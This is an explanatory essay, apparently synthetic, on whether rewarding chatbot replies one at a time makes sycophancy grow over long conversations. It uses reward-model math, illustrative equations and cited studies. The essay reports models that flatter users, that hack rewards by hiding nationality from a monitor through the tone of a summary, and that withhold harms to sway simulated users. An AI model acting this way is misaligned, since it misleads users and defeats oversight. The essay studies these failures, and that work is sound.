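# Per-turn reward and rising sycophancy in long chatbot conversations

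## How chat models are trained on approval, and what a long conversation is to them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A language model is first trained on web pages and other text. After this training it continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it a second time, and much of this training has relied on human approval, with people marking the replies they prefer. A model trained on approval may learn to agree with its users, praise their plans and affirm their view of themselves. Here, "validation" means any such behaviour, warranted or not, and "sycophancy" means validation that the facts, or the user's own interests, do not warrant.

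In 2025 the press reported cases of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions over long conversations. Chat models are trained on approval, mostly of one reply at a time. One explanation for the reported cases, the per-turn account, is that this training makes a model validate its user a little more at each turn (one user message and the model's reply), until it validates the user far more than a person would have approved of at the start. The account combines the claim that approval training makes models sycophantic with the claim that it makes sycophancy grow within a conversation. The first claim could be true and the second false, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

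### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking shows which reply in every pair the contractor preferred, so a set of nine yields 36 comparisons.

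From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The number has a meaning only through differences:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies to it, and r is the score. The predicted chance that people pick A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about as often.

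In the last step the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this would drag the model a long way from where it began, so the objective includes a charge for distance:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to each possible reply y, and π₀ for the probabilities the same model gave before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average, over replies written by π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under π than under π₀. It is zero when nothing has changed. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

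The best solution to this problem multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this form in their experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If two replies start out equally likely and the warmer one scores one point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.25. Real training only approaches this solution, but the calculation shows why a small, steady preference in the scores can become a dominant habit in the model.

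The second training no longer relies on approval alone. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that checkable rewards, such as those for right answers in mathematics and passing tests in code, are now standard, while preference-based reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks that no program can mark. Talking someone through a personal crisis is one such task. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies among the things the company weighs when it chooses reward signals. How much each counts in a current commercial model is not public. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

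### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model estimates what people prefer, and a strong optimiser will exploit the errors in that estimate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy alone and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

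The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning the gold score follows

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Past d = exp(a/b) it drops below zero, which is the score of the model before any of this training. Bigger proxies have a smaller b, so their peak comes later and stands higher. This pattern, in which training against an imperfect score raises the score while lowering the quality it stood for, is over-optimisation.

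The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard in these experiments than its place in the objective suggests. It acted like stopping training early. The model settled sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model its gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the best attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000, the range they tested.

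*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, show a rise and fall that fits the same formula. The pattern also appears when the labels are not artificial. Baldo and colleagues trained a model as a counsellor against a reward model built from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score rose throughout, while the score on an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The habits that spread included a trivial one, beginning replies with "Okay", which went from almost no replies to about 60% of them.

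Gao and colleagues also noted that their design could not capture the gap between human labels and what people need, which may be the more important gap for sycophancy. Their gold model was correct by definition, but real labels can be wrong because raters sometimes choose a reply that only looks right. If raters tend to prefer flattery, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score flattery highly, and training will produce sycophancy without the kind of over-optimisation studied in the gold-and-proxy experiments.

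### What the score covers, and where it stops

InstructGPT's training environment presented a prompt, took a reply, returned a reward and ended the episode. The prompt may be a single question or a conversation already dozens of messages long. In their main experiments, Baldo and colleagues took a counselling conversation from a dataset, had the model write the next reply, and scored that reply. People can also compare replies one turn at a time. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at every turn. A per-turn reward is a score for a single reply that takes into account the conversation so far but not later turns. Some researchers have instead trained models on conversation-level reward, a score for a whole conversation or its outcome.

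In the comparison formula, both replies in a pair answer the same x, so adding ten points to every reply's score at turn 30 would not change the predicted choices. The data therefore contain judgments about which of two replies is better at turn 30, but not about whether the conversation has become worse since turn 3. A rater who reads back through the history may notice a drift and favour the reply that corrects it, but the procedure does not require this.

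Approval training scores the whole reply but not the rest of the conversation, a distinction often blurred in discussions of whether such training is short-sighted. A language model produces text one fragment (a token) at a time, and its first training rewards only the prediction of the next token. In approval training, the reward arrives once, for the complete reply, and as Lambert explains, the algorithm usually credits it to every token without discounting the earlier ones. An opening sentence that adds nothing by itself therefore gains if it leads to a good ending. The score does not include the user's next message or anything the model writes in answer to it. In the usual set-up, Lambert notes, the model's reply does not even determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset.

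Approval training has a horizon of one reply, which is longer than a token and shorter than a conversation. The training is called myopic because only the current reply's score counts, though the finished model may or may not behave myopically. Raters can reduce this myopia a little by marking down a reply that they expect to end badly, but the score then reflects their guess about the future, not what actually happens.

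### A conversation is one long text

The model's weights are fixed after training, and a chat does not change them, however long it runs. At turn 30, the software gives the model the transcript of the first 29 turns and the new message, and the model computes its reply from that text. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer interactions, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write this as a probability π_θ(r_t | h_t, z_t), where the reply r at turn t depends on the history h up to that turn and any extra material z, such as stored notes or retrieved documents. The weights θ have no subscript t because, unlike h and z, they do not change from turn to turn.

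The history includes the model's own earlier replies. If the model called a business idea brilliant at turn 4, that sentence is part of the input at turn 5 and at every later turn while the transcript still fits. Models respond strongly to patterns in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a chat outgrows the space available, the software has to cut or summarise the older part, or fetch pieces of it when needed. Some products also insert notes from earlier chats. OpenAI saw cases where this kind of memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

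Any rise in validation between turn 1 and turn 30 must therefore come through changes in the input text. The relevant change could be what the user has said since, what the model has said since, stored notes, or the added length. Approval training can still be the underlying cause, but only because it had already determined how the model responds to such text. This makes the rise easier to study, because experimenters can take a real transcript, delete the model's compliments or swap in another model's replies, and rerun the next turn to see whether the validation remains.

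A company can replace the model behind a chat while the chat is still going on, which matters for chats that last for days. OpenAI rolled out a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it on 28 April. A user whose conversation ran through that week could have seen a sudden increase in validation caused by the new model rather than by the conversation's length.

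### Level and slope

A model's average amount of validation is its level, and the change in validation per turn is its slope. Suppose a user spends 21 turns on a mediocre business plan, and a reader scores the unwarranted praise in the replies from 0 to 10. With invented scores for turns 1, 11 and 21, three models might look like this:

- Always sycophantic: 7, 7, 7.
- Increasingly sycophantic: 3, 5, 7.
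- Sycophantic only under pressure: 3, 3, 7, where the user objects angrily at turn 21 and at no other point.

All three models score the same at turn 21, so a test of late replies alone cannot distinguish them. The always-sycophantic model has the highest level and a slope of zero. Fitting a straight line to each of the other two models' scores does not distinguish those two, because both lines rise by exactly 0.2 a turn. Their scores would differ at turn 22 if the user calmed down, or in a second conversation where the angry objection came at turn 2.

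## How rewarding each reply separately could make validation climb

In the per-turn account, someone who compares two replies at turn 5 of a chat about a business plan picks the more encouraging one slightly more often than not, so training makes encouragement more likely. The encouraging reply then becomes part of the transcript, and the replies at turn 6 seem warm or cool by comparison with it. The user, who has just heard that the plan is promising, also comes back with a bolder version. The person choosing again tends to prefer a reply slightly warmer than the last one. Nobody compares the reply at turn 30 with what the user or a rater would have wanted at turn 1. Each choice can look reasonable to the person who makes it, but the chatbot can still end up telling someone that a mediocre plan will transform an industry.

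This explanation works even if raters are careful and the model isn't scheming. It would also explain how developers could miss the problem, since if they tested single replies, each would seem only slightly too warm. But a preference for warmth doesn't by itself explain why each reply is warmer than the last.

The nearest published statement comes from Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that AI companies should offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They write that the "turn-level reward favors staying agreeable and keeping the thread going", and that repeated small nudges can add up to changed beliefs and habits. In their argument, however, it is the effect on the user that accumulates. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but over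 weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no evaluation of a single turn will penalise it. The answer in week six need not be any warmer than the answer in week one, so the harm can grow while the level of validation stays constant. They also describe chatbots that kept up the same enthusiasm while users reported lost sleep and mounting distress. In such a case sycophancy rises even if validation stays constant, because the facts warrant less validation than before.

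*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), which tests how models hold up when users keep pushing wrong answers, argues that sycophancy grows within a conversation. It suggests that each biased message from the user may act as an update signal, that these updates compound, and that models also anchor on their own earlier replies. It attributes the underlying agreeableness partly to approval training, but it does not make the per-turn account's distinctive claim that the compounding comes from rewarding one reply at a time.

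### A fixed preference gives a fixed level

A little algebra shows what is missing. The models in this section are illustrations with invented numbers, not findings. Let v be the validation in a reply, on a scale where 0 is what an honest adviser would offer. Suppose that raters like a reply best when it is warmer than that by an amount d, and that a pull towards honesty, of strength k, counts against every departure from 0:

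score = −(v − d)² − k·v²

The score is highest at v = d/(1 + k). With d = 1 and k = 0.1, that is 0.91 at both turn 1 and turn 30, because the formula does not depend on the conversation history. Training on this score would produce a model that is always a bit too warm but does not become more sycophantic as the conversation goes on.

Such a model could still show a rise if users' messages changed for reasons unrelated to its replies. In the multi-turn test *FIGS* (2026), 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, but pressure, flattery and new disclosures also built up over the five user turns. For the conversation itself to cause a rise, something in the transcript has to feed back into the next reply, which could happen in at least three ways.

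### Route A: approval is relative to what the user is used to

Suppose raters want a reply to be slightly warmer than the previous reply, instead of slightly warmer than an honest adviser. The only change to the score is the reference point:

score = −(v(t) − v(t−1) − d)² − k·v(t)²

The best reply at turn t is now

v(t) = (v(t−1) + d)/(1 + k)

where d is the extra validation sought at each turn and k is again the pull towards honesty. With d = 1, k = 0.1 and v(0) = 0, the first three replies contain 0.91, 1.74 and 2.49 units of validation. The increments shrink, because the pull towards honesty grows with v while the taste for extra warmth stays the same, and validation levels off at d/k = 10. That ceiling is eleven times the level of the fixed-preference model, although the raters' taste for extra warmth is the same size in both. If k is zero, nothing stops the climb and validation rises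 by one unit per turn without limit.

Route A therefore requires raters, or the reward model trained on their choices, to judge warmth against the tone of the conversation so far. That is a strong assumption, because a paid rater who opens a transcript at turn 20 did not take part in the first 19 turns and has not grown used to their tone. The rater might read a cooler reply as a sudden withdrawal, as route A assumes, or might find the existing tone absurd and prefer the cooler reply. The comparisons must also include enough already warm conversations for the reward model to learn the pattern.

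The psychological evidence for the assumption is suggestive at best. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that short-term gains in well-being may not last because people habituate, but that research concerns happiness, not ratings of chatbots. Habituation can also turn people away from what they are used to. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that users tire quickly of highly similar recommendations, and notes that boredom creates a negative feedback loop. Someone tired of praise may want either stronger praise or criticism.

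Research on other kinds of drift also describes a climb that levels off. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracks how far models' output diverges over a conversation and fits a straight line relating the change at each turn to the current divergence. If the line slopes downwards, the drift has an equilibrium. Route A has this form, since its change per turn is (d − k·v(t−1))/(1 + k), which is zero at d/k. The reported correlations between divergence and its next change are stronger than −0.7, but a series of independent random numbers would also give about −0.7. The result is therefore better evidence against endless drift than for an active pull back, and it concerns divergence in general, not validation.

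### Route B: validation emboldens the user

In route B the raters' taste can stay fixed, and the user changes. Let u be the size of the user's claim, from "I have an idea" up to "I have overturned physics". The model's policy, meaning its rule for responding to a given input, is to offer some validation whatever the user says and more for a larger claim. The validation then encourages a larger claim on the next turn:

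v(t) = b + c·u(t)

u(t+1) = u(t) + a·v(t)

The constant b is the validation a reply gives regardless of the claim, c is the extra validation per unit of claim, and a is how much each unit of validation raises the user's next claim. With a = 0.2, b = 1, c = 0.5 and u(0) = 1, the first reply contains 1.5 units of validation, which raises the claim to 1.3. The second reply contains 1.65 units and the third 1.82. Substituting one equation into the other shows that each reply contains 1 + a·c times as much validation as the one before. Here, validation grows 10% a turn even though the policy never changes, and after 20 turns it is about 6.7 times its starting level.

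| Illustrative model | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 11 | Reply 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference (d = 1, k = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Route A (d = 1, k = 0.1) | 0.91 | 1.74 | 2.49 | 6.50 | 8.65 |
| Route A with no pull towards honesty (k = 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| Route B (c = 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 3.89 | 10.09 |
| Route B with pushback on large claims (c = −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

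The last row shows what an honest model might do. If c is negative, the model becomes more sceptical as the claim outgrows the evidence, validation shrinks, and the user's claim settles at 2 instead of growing indefinitely. When c is zero, validation stays at 1 throughout, but the claim grows by 0.2 a turn. That resembles the reassurance example of Anderson and colleagues, in which a constant level of reassurance keeps moving the user further. A user's growing conviction therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot's validation has grown.

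The sign and size of c matter more for the per-turn account than b does. Approval training that raised only b would make every reply warmer but leave the growth rate at 10%. To cause the growth, training has to teach the model to give bigger claims more validation. It might do this if raters like replies that match the user's excitement. But a language model could also learn this pattern in pretraining, since people in ordinary text often answer enthusiasm with enthusiasm.

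*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same kind of equation for software that chooses which articles or videos to show. In its linear model, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing is multiplied by one constant and increased by another at each step, as the user's claim is in route B. The paper also reports simulations in which interest in an item rose slightly when the user clicked on it and fell slightly when the user ignored it. A recommender that did no planning and showed the five items of greatest current interest soon narrowed the simulated user's interests to a handful. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Interests became extreme because of how the paper assumed users behave, and the recommender determined how fast this happened. Route B also depends on a fact about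 users that reasoning about reward cannot establish.

Real users also have friends, deadlines and failed experiments, which make their claims more modest. If these influences remove a share m of the claim at each turn, the claim settles at a·b/(m − a·c) when m is greater than a·c. With m = 0.2, both the claim and the validation level off at 2. With m = 0.05, both grow without limit. The same chatbot, with the same policy, could therefore be harmless for one user and dangerous for another who was somewhat more isolated.

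Several researchers have described the loop between user and chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), whose title borrows the psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce a delusion, calls it "bidirectional belief amplification". *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models it in more mathematical detail, with separate parameters for echoing and flattery. That model has two stable states, so the user's opinion can switch from a sound interpretation to a delusional one instead of changing steadily. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds that sycophancy can mislead even an ideally rational simulated user. None of these papers attributes the loop to per-turn reward. Route B, as written above, also omits the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that this was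 the dominant pathway in over 390,000 messages involving 19 participants, though it also found patterns consistent with mutual amplification.

### Route C: long conversations are unfamiliar territory

A reward model learns from comparisons between replies. If few of those comparisons come from late in long conversations, the model has to extrapolate when it scores a reply at turn 60, and its errors probably grow as the conversation gets longer.

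For validation to climb, the reward model's errors must increasingly favour it as a chat goes on. Larger errors alone would make late replies strange without making them more flattering. One plausible reason for the bias is that warm replies tend to win approval in short chats, where a reward model can easily learn the connection. Signs that warmth has become a mistake, such as a user who has stopped sleeping or has fallen out with everyone who doubts their theory, appear mostly in long chats. A reward model trained on few examples of these signs would keep rewarding warmth when they appeared.

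In the earlier formulas, the pull towards honesty k would weaken with depth while the taste for warmth d stayed the same. If k fell from 1 to 0.1 over a conversation, the fixed-preference model's validation would rise from 0.5 to 0.91, and it could never pass 1. The same fall in k would raise the ceiling in route A from 1 to 10. In this illustration, route C yields a modest climb on its own but could make the other routes much worse.

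If the comparisons contain few long conversations, the prompts used to train the chat model may contain few as well. The reward model's mistakes at turn 60 would then hardly matter, because training would rarely have applied them. Late in a conversation, the chat model would be extrapolating from short chats, and a more accurate reward model would not correct this unless developers also trained on longer conversations. Ordinary over-optimisation does not settle the matter either, because Gao and colleagues measured how quality falls as training moves a model away from its starting point, not as a conversation gets longer.

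### Myopia removes a brake

In all of these routes, raters' tastes, users' reactions or gaps in the data push validation up. The reward's short horizon does not itself push validation up, but it leaves out any harm that validation causes later.

Route A shows this most clearly. Imagine that training maximised the total score over a long conversation, with each later turn counting γ times as much as the turn before it. Extra warmth would still earn approval now. But it would also raise the standard for the next reply, and so lose approval there. Working through the sum, validation settles at

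(1 − γ)·d/k

With γ = 0, which is per-turn reward, the ceiling on validation is 10, as before. With γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 1. With γ = 1, the gain from extra warmth now and the loss one turn later cancel, so only the pull towards honesty remains and validation stays at 0. (In a conversation of known length, validation would still climb in the last few turns, because few turns remain in which extra warmth could reduce the reward.) The raters' tastes are the same in all three cases.

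*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes how a short horizon can hide the long-term costs of influencing someone. Its example is clickbait, which gains attention now but later leaves users disillusioned with the service. A recommender that optimises only the next step will choose clickbait every time, unlike one with a longer horizon. The paper lists approval training for language models as an example of roughly myopic reward.

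Rewarding each reply separately can fail to discourage rising validation without giving the model an incentive to cause it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a myopic learner has no incentive to change its users, because doing so could only improve its performance later. That doesn't give it an incentive to preserve their preferences, though, and the paper adds that users may change anyway as a side effect.

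*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports this side effect in a simulation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement made simulated users' preferences converge on one point. A myopic recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, pushed them the same way, but less far. On the paper's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The simulated users were choosing content, so these figures don't measure the size of any effect in chat. The simulation does show that a system can shift preferences without an incentive to do so, and that one with that incentive can shift them more.

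### Why a short horizon can still be the safer choice

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, regard myopia as a safety feature. Their view is compatible with the per-turn account, though the two seem to conflict.

The argument concerns reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step hacks. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that score well only in combination, such as an early move that corrupts a later evaluation. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it can teach the early move even when nobody understands what the move is for. Myopic training counts only the immediate score, so the early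 move gets no credit for the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that, at any step, their myopically trained agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all.

One of their experiments had a language model process loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted which decision would earn the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to get nationality past the monitor by describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants, then used the tone to decide. With the same rewards but myopic optimisation,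 it did not learn to do this.

A small error in a long-horizon reward can reinforce an elaborate plan that no person has examined. Approval limits the effect of such an error to one action that someone looked at and liked, which is a good reason to prefer it when the danger is a hidden plan. That limit is less reassuring when the same small error recurs at every turn and each reply becomes part of the input to the next.

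Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as a single-step hack and say that their method cannot fix it. According to the safety argument, myopic training gives a model no reason to manoeuvre its user towards some later reward. This is compatible with the per-turn account, in which the user may end up badly off without any manoeuvring.

The method's full name is "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and the approval comes from an overseer who judges how an action will affect the rest of the task. Chat training, as the per-turn account describes it, has the myopic optimisation but little of this foresight. In Route A, if raters deducted p points for each unit of warmth because they expected warmth to raise the standard later, the ceiling would fall from d/k to (d − p/2)/k. With p = 1.8, a model that does not plan ahead would have a ceiling of 1, the same as a planning model with γ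 = 0.9.

This remedy is hard for raters, who would have to foresee at turn 3 where a pleasant conversation might be by turn 60. Basing approval on how the conversation turned out would be easier, but when Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task, reward hacking returned. They scored each rewritten application by letting a frozen model, one whose weights no longer changed, make the loan decision. The model in training learned to hide nationality in the sentiment of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that sentiment. A developer who replaces per-turn approval with a score for outcomes may therefore make the raters' task easier but bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for present systems, since it can reduce performance and they consider the risk it addresses to be limited so far.

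### A model that cultivates its user

A model that planned for future approval would have a reason to change its user on purpose. In route B, one extra unit of validation in the first reply adds a total of about 5.7 units to the next 20 replies, because it emboldens the user and the effect grows by 10% a turn. If users reward the validation they receive, training on the whole conversation would give the model credit for all of this added validation, while training on single replies would give it none. Training over a longer horizon can therefore restrain the climb in route A but steepen it in route B.

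*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also concludes that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. In one of its examples, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but doing so yields a net gain in reward only from the third step of influence onwards, so a system with a shorter horizon would not do it. The paper also proves a broader result in a simple class of cases, that if a changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, the best strategy over a long enough horizon is to change them.

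Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a small version of this behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot advised users who were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful step. These users were undecided, so the model did more than agree with what they already wanted. The conversations had only two turns, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. They also note that training which maximises only short-term outcomes may encourage greedier ways of gaming feedback,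 which is closer to what the per-turn account describes.

Cultivation differs from drift in that it gives up approval now for more approval later. Krueger and colleagues tested for this kind of trade with a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always lowers the learner's score by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. A myopic learner, which considers only the present round, should therefore never cooperate, and simple learners trained only on the present reward almost never did. But when the researchers trained a population of such learners and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, cooperation often spread, although each learner's own training was still myopic. One standard learning algorithm sometimes cooperated even without this selection, although it was set to maximize only the present reward.

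A chatbot company could reproduce that selection without intending to. Suppose it trains each version of a model on single replies, tests several versions on the public, and keeps the one whose users return most often. Choosing versions this way rewards longer-term effects on users that the training ignores, and over many releases it could favour a model that gradually shapes its users so that they keep coming back.

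## Rival explanations and the predictions that separate them

If a chatbot starts out measured and is calling its user a genius 200 turns later, per-turn reward would explain the change, but so would at least four other accounts that do not depend on how many turns the reward covers. The chatbot may have been equally sycophantic all along while the user's beliefs changed. It may have copied the tone of its own earlier replies. The length of the text may have weakened its safeguards, or the chatbot may have followed the user's lead. Approval training could have made the model sycophantic in all four cases, but none requires that training to make sycophancy grow within a conversation.

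### A constant chatbot and a user who learns from it

The fullest version of this rival is the simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues. An ideal Bayesian revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. In the simulation, such a user talks to a bot about a question with two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts out undecided, at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

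1. The user voices one of the two opinions, picked at random according to the strength of her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion seven times in ten.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, comparable to two headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
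4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Evidence that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each danger report therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, and each safety report divides them by 1.5. If n is the number of danger reports so far minus the number of safety reports, her belief is

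P(danger) = 1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

She passes 99% confidence when n reaches 12.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot (π = 0), but they were already significantly more common at π = 0.1 and occurred in half of conversations at π = 1. At π = 1 the bot's replies carried no information about vaccines, so users were equally likely to become certain of either answer.

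The rates in between can be estimated from the rules. The chance that the next report points to danger is

π · P(danger) + (1 − π) · 2/5

This implies that about 0.8% of conversations of unlimited length spiral catastrophically at π = 0, 3% at π = 0.1, 31% at π = 0.5 and 44% at π = 0.8. Stopping at round 100 lowers these figures slightly. Chandra and colleagues cite another group's measurement of 0.5 to 0.7 as a rough estimate of π for leading models. These figures don't mean that a third of real users will spiral, since few people start exactly undecided and most have sources other than a chatbot.

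The same formula shows why users end up so far apart. At π = 0.8, the next report is more likely than not to point to danger once the user's belief in danger passes 52.5%, so a couple of unlucky rounds at the start can push the user past that threshold. The threshold is 60% at π = 0.5 and 90% at π = 0.2. The researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every value of π above zero, because its claims did not depend on the user's opinion.

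The bot's sycophancy rate stays constant throughout a conversation, and the bot isn't trying to convince anyone, but its transcripts could still make it look increasingly sycophantic. At π = 0.8, as the user goes from undecided to 99% sure of the false answer, the share of replies supporting that answer rises from 48% to 87%. The share supporting whatever she has just said falls slightly, from 90% to 88%. A researcher would therefore see sycophancy rise if they counted endorsements of the false answer, but not if they counted agreement with the user's latest message.

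Two obvious remedies reduce the problem without removing it. One is a bot that reports only true evidence but chooses which piece to report. It caused fewer spirals, but the rate of spirals still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, the chance that at least one points to danger is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a single piece picked at random. With five pieces it would be 92%, and a real chatbot can choose from far more than five facts.

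The other remedy is to make the user aware that bots flatter. This user starts with no idea how sycophantic the bot is, so she treats every value of π as equally likely and updates her beliefs about the bot and about vaccines together. She spiralled much less often. Sycophancy still raised the rate significantly for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate declined from 0.6 upwards because so much flattery is easy to detect. She was more vulnerable to the truth-only bot than to the bot that made things up. The researchers suggest that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

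Other models reach a similar result by different means. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* multiplies two fixed numbers, one for how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and one for how much the user enjoys flattery. If the user has no initial leaning and drifts towards either view at the same rate r, her belief returns to neutral when the product is below 2r and settles at one extreme or the other when it is above 2r. With r = 0.5 and an echo strength of 0.8, her belief returns to neutral if her taste for flattery is 1 (a product of 0.8) but settles at an extreme if it is 1.5 (a product of 1.2). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) traces the error to a single step, in which the user treats an example that the AI chose to fit her hypothesis as independent evidence. She can make this mistake without being biased.

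This rival explanation is simple because it needs approval training to have made the model sycophantic only once, and every later change happens in the user. In route B's terms, c is zero, so the chatbot gives a large claim no more validation than a small one. The explanation can't account for a chatbot that was critical of a claim at turn 3 and effusive about the same claim at turn 60.

### A model that continues its own tone

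Self-consistency could explain the rise in sycophancy. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text plausibly, and if the assistant has already praised the user's theory nine times, the most plausible continuation is a tenth compliment. This explanation doesn't require that training rewarded the tenth compliment, or that it rewarded warmth more in late replies than in early ones.

Models carry over features of their earlier replies that have nothing to do with approval. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. With its first answer still in the transcript, the model kept a setting from the old method and introduced a bug. When the researchers removed that answer, the model wrote correct code. They call this context pollution and found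 that it spreads errors, fabrications and habits of style. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) offers an explanation for tasks that the user describes bit by bit: each reply records the model's guess about what the user wants, and later replies remain anchored to outdated guesses.

However, copying an earlier tone would keep validation at the same level, so something else has to make it rise. One possibility is that the model's replies depend on what sort of assistant the transcript seems to show. In an invented example, a flatterer validates the user in 90% of replies and a candid assistant in 45%, and the model initially assigns a 20% probability to the assistant being a flatterer. Its first reply then validates the user with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 54%. If it does, the probability that the assistant is a flatterer rises to one third,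 and the next reply validates with probability 60%. After four validating replies in a row, the probability that the next reply validates is 81%.

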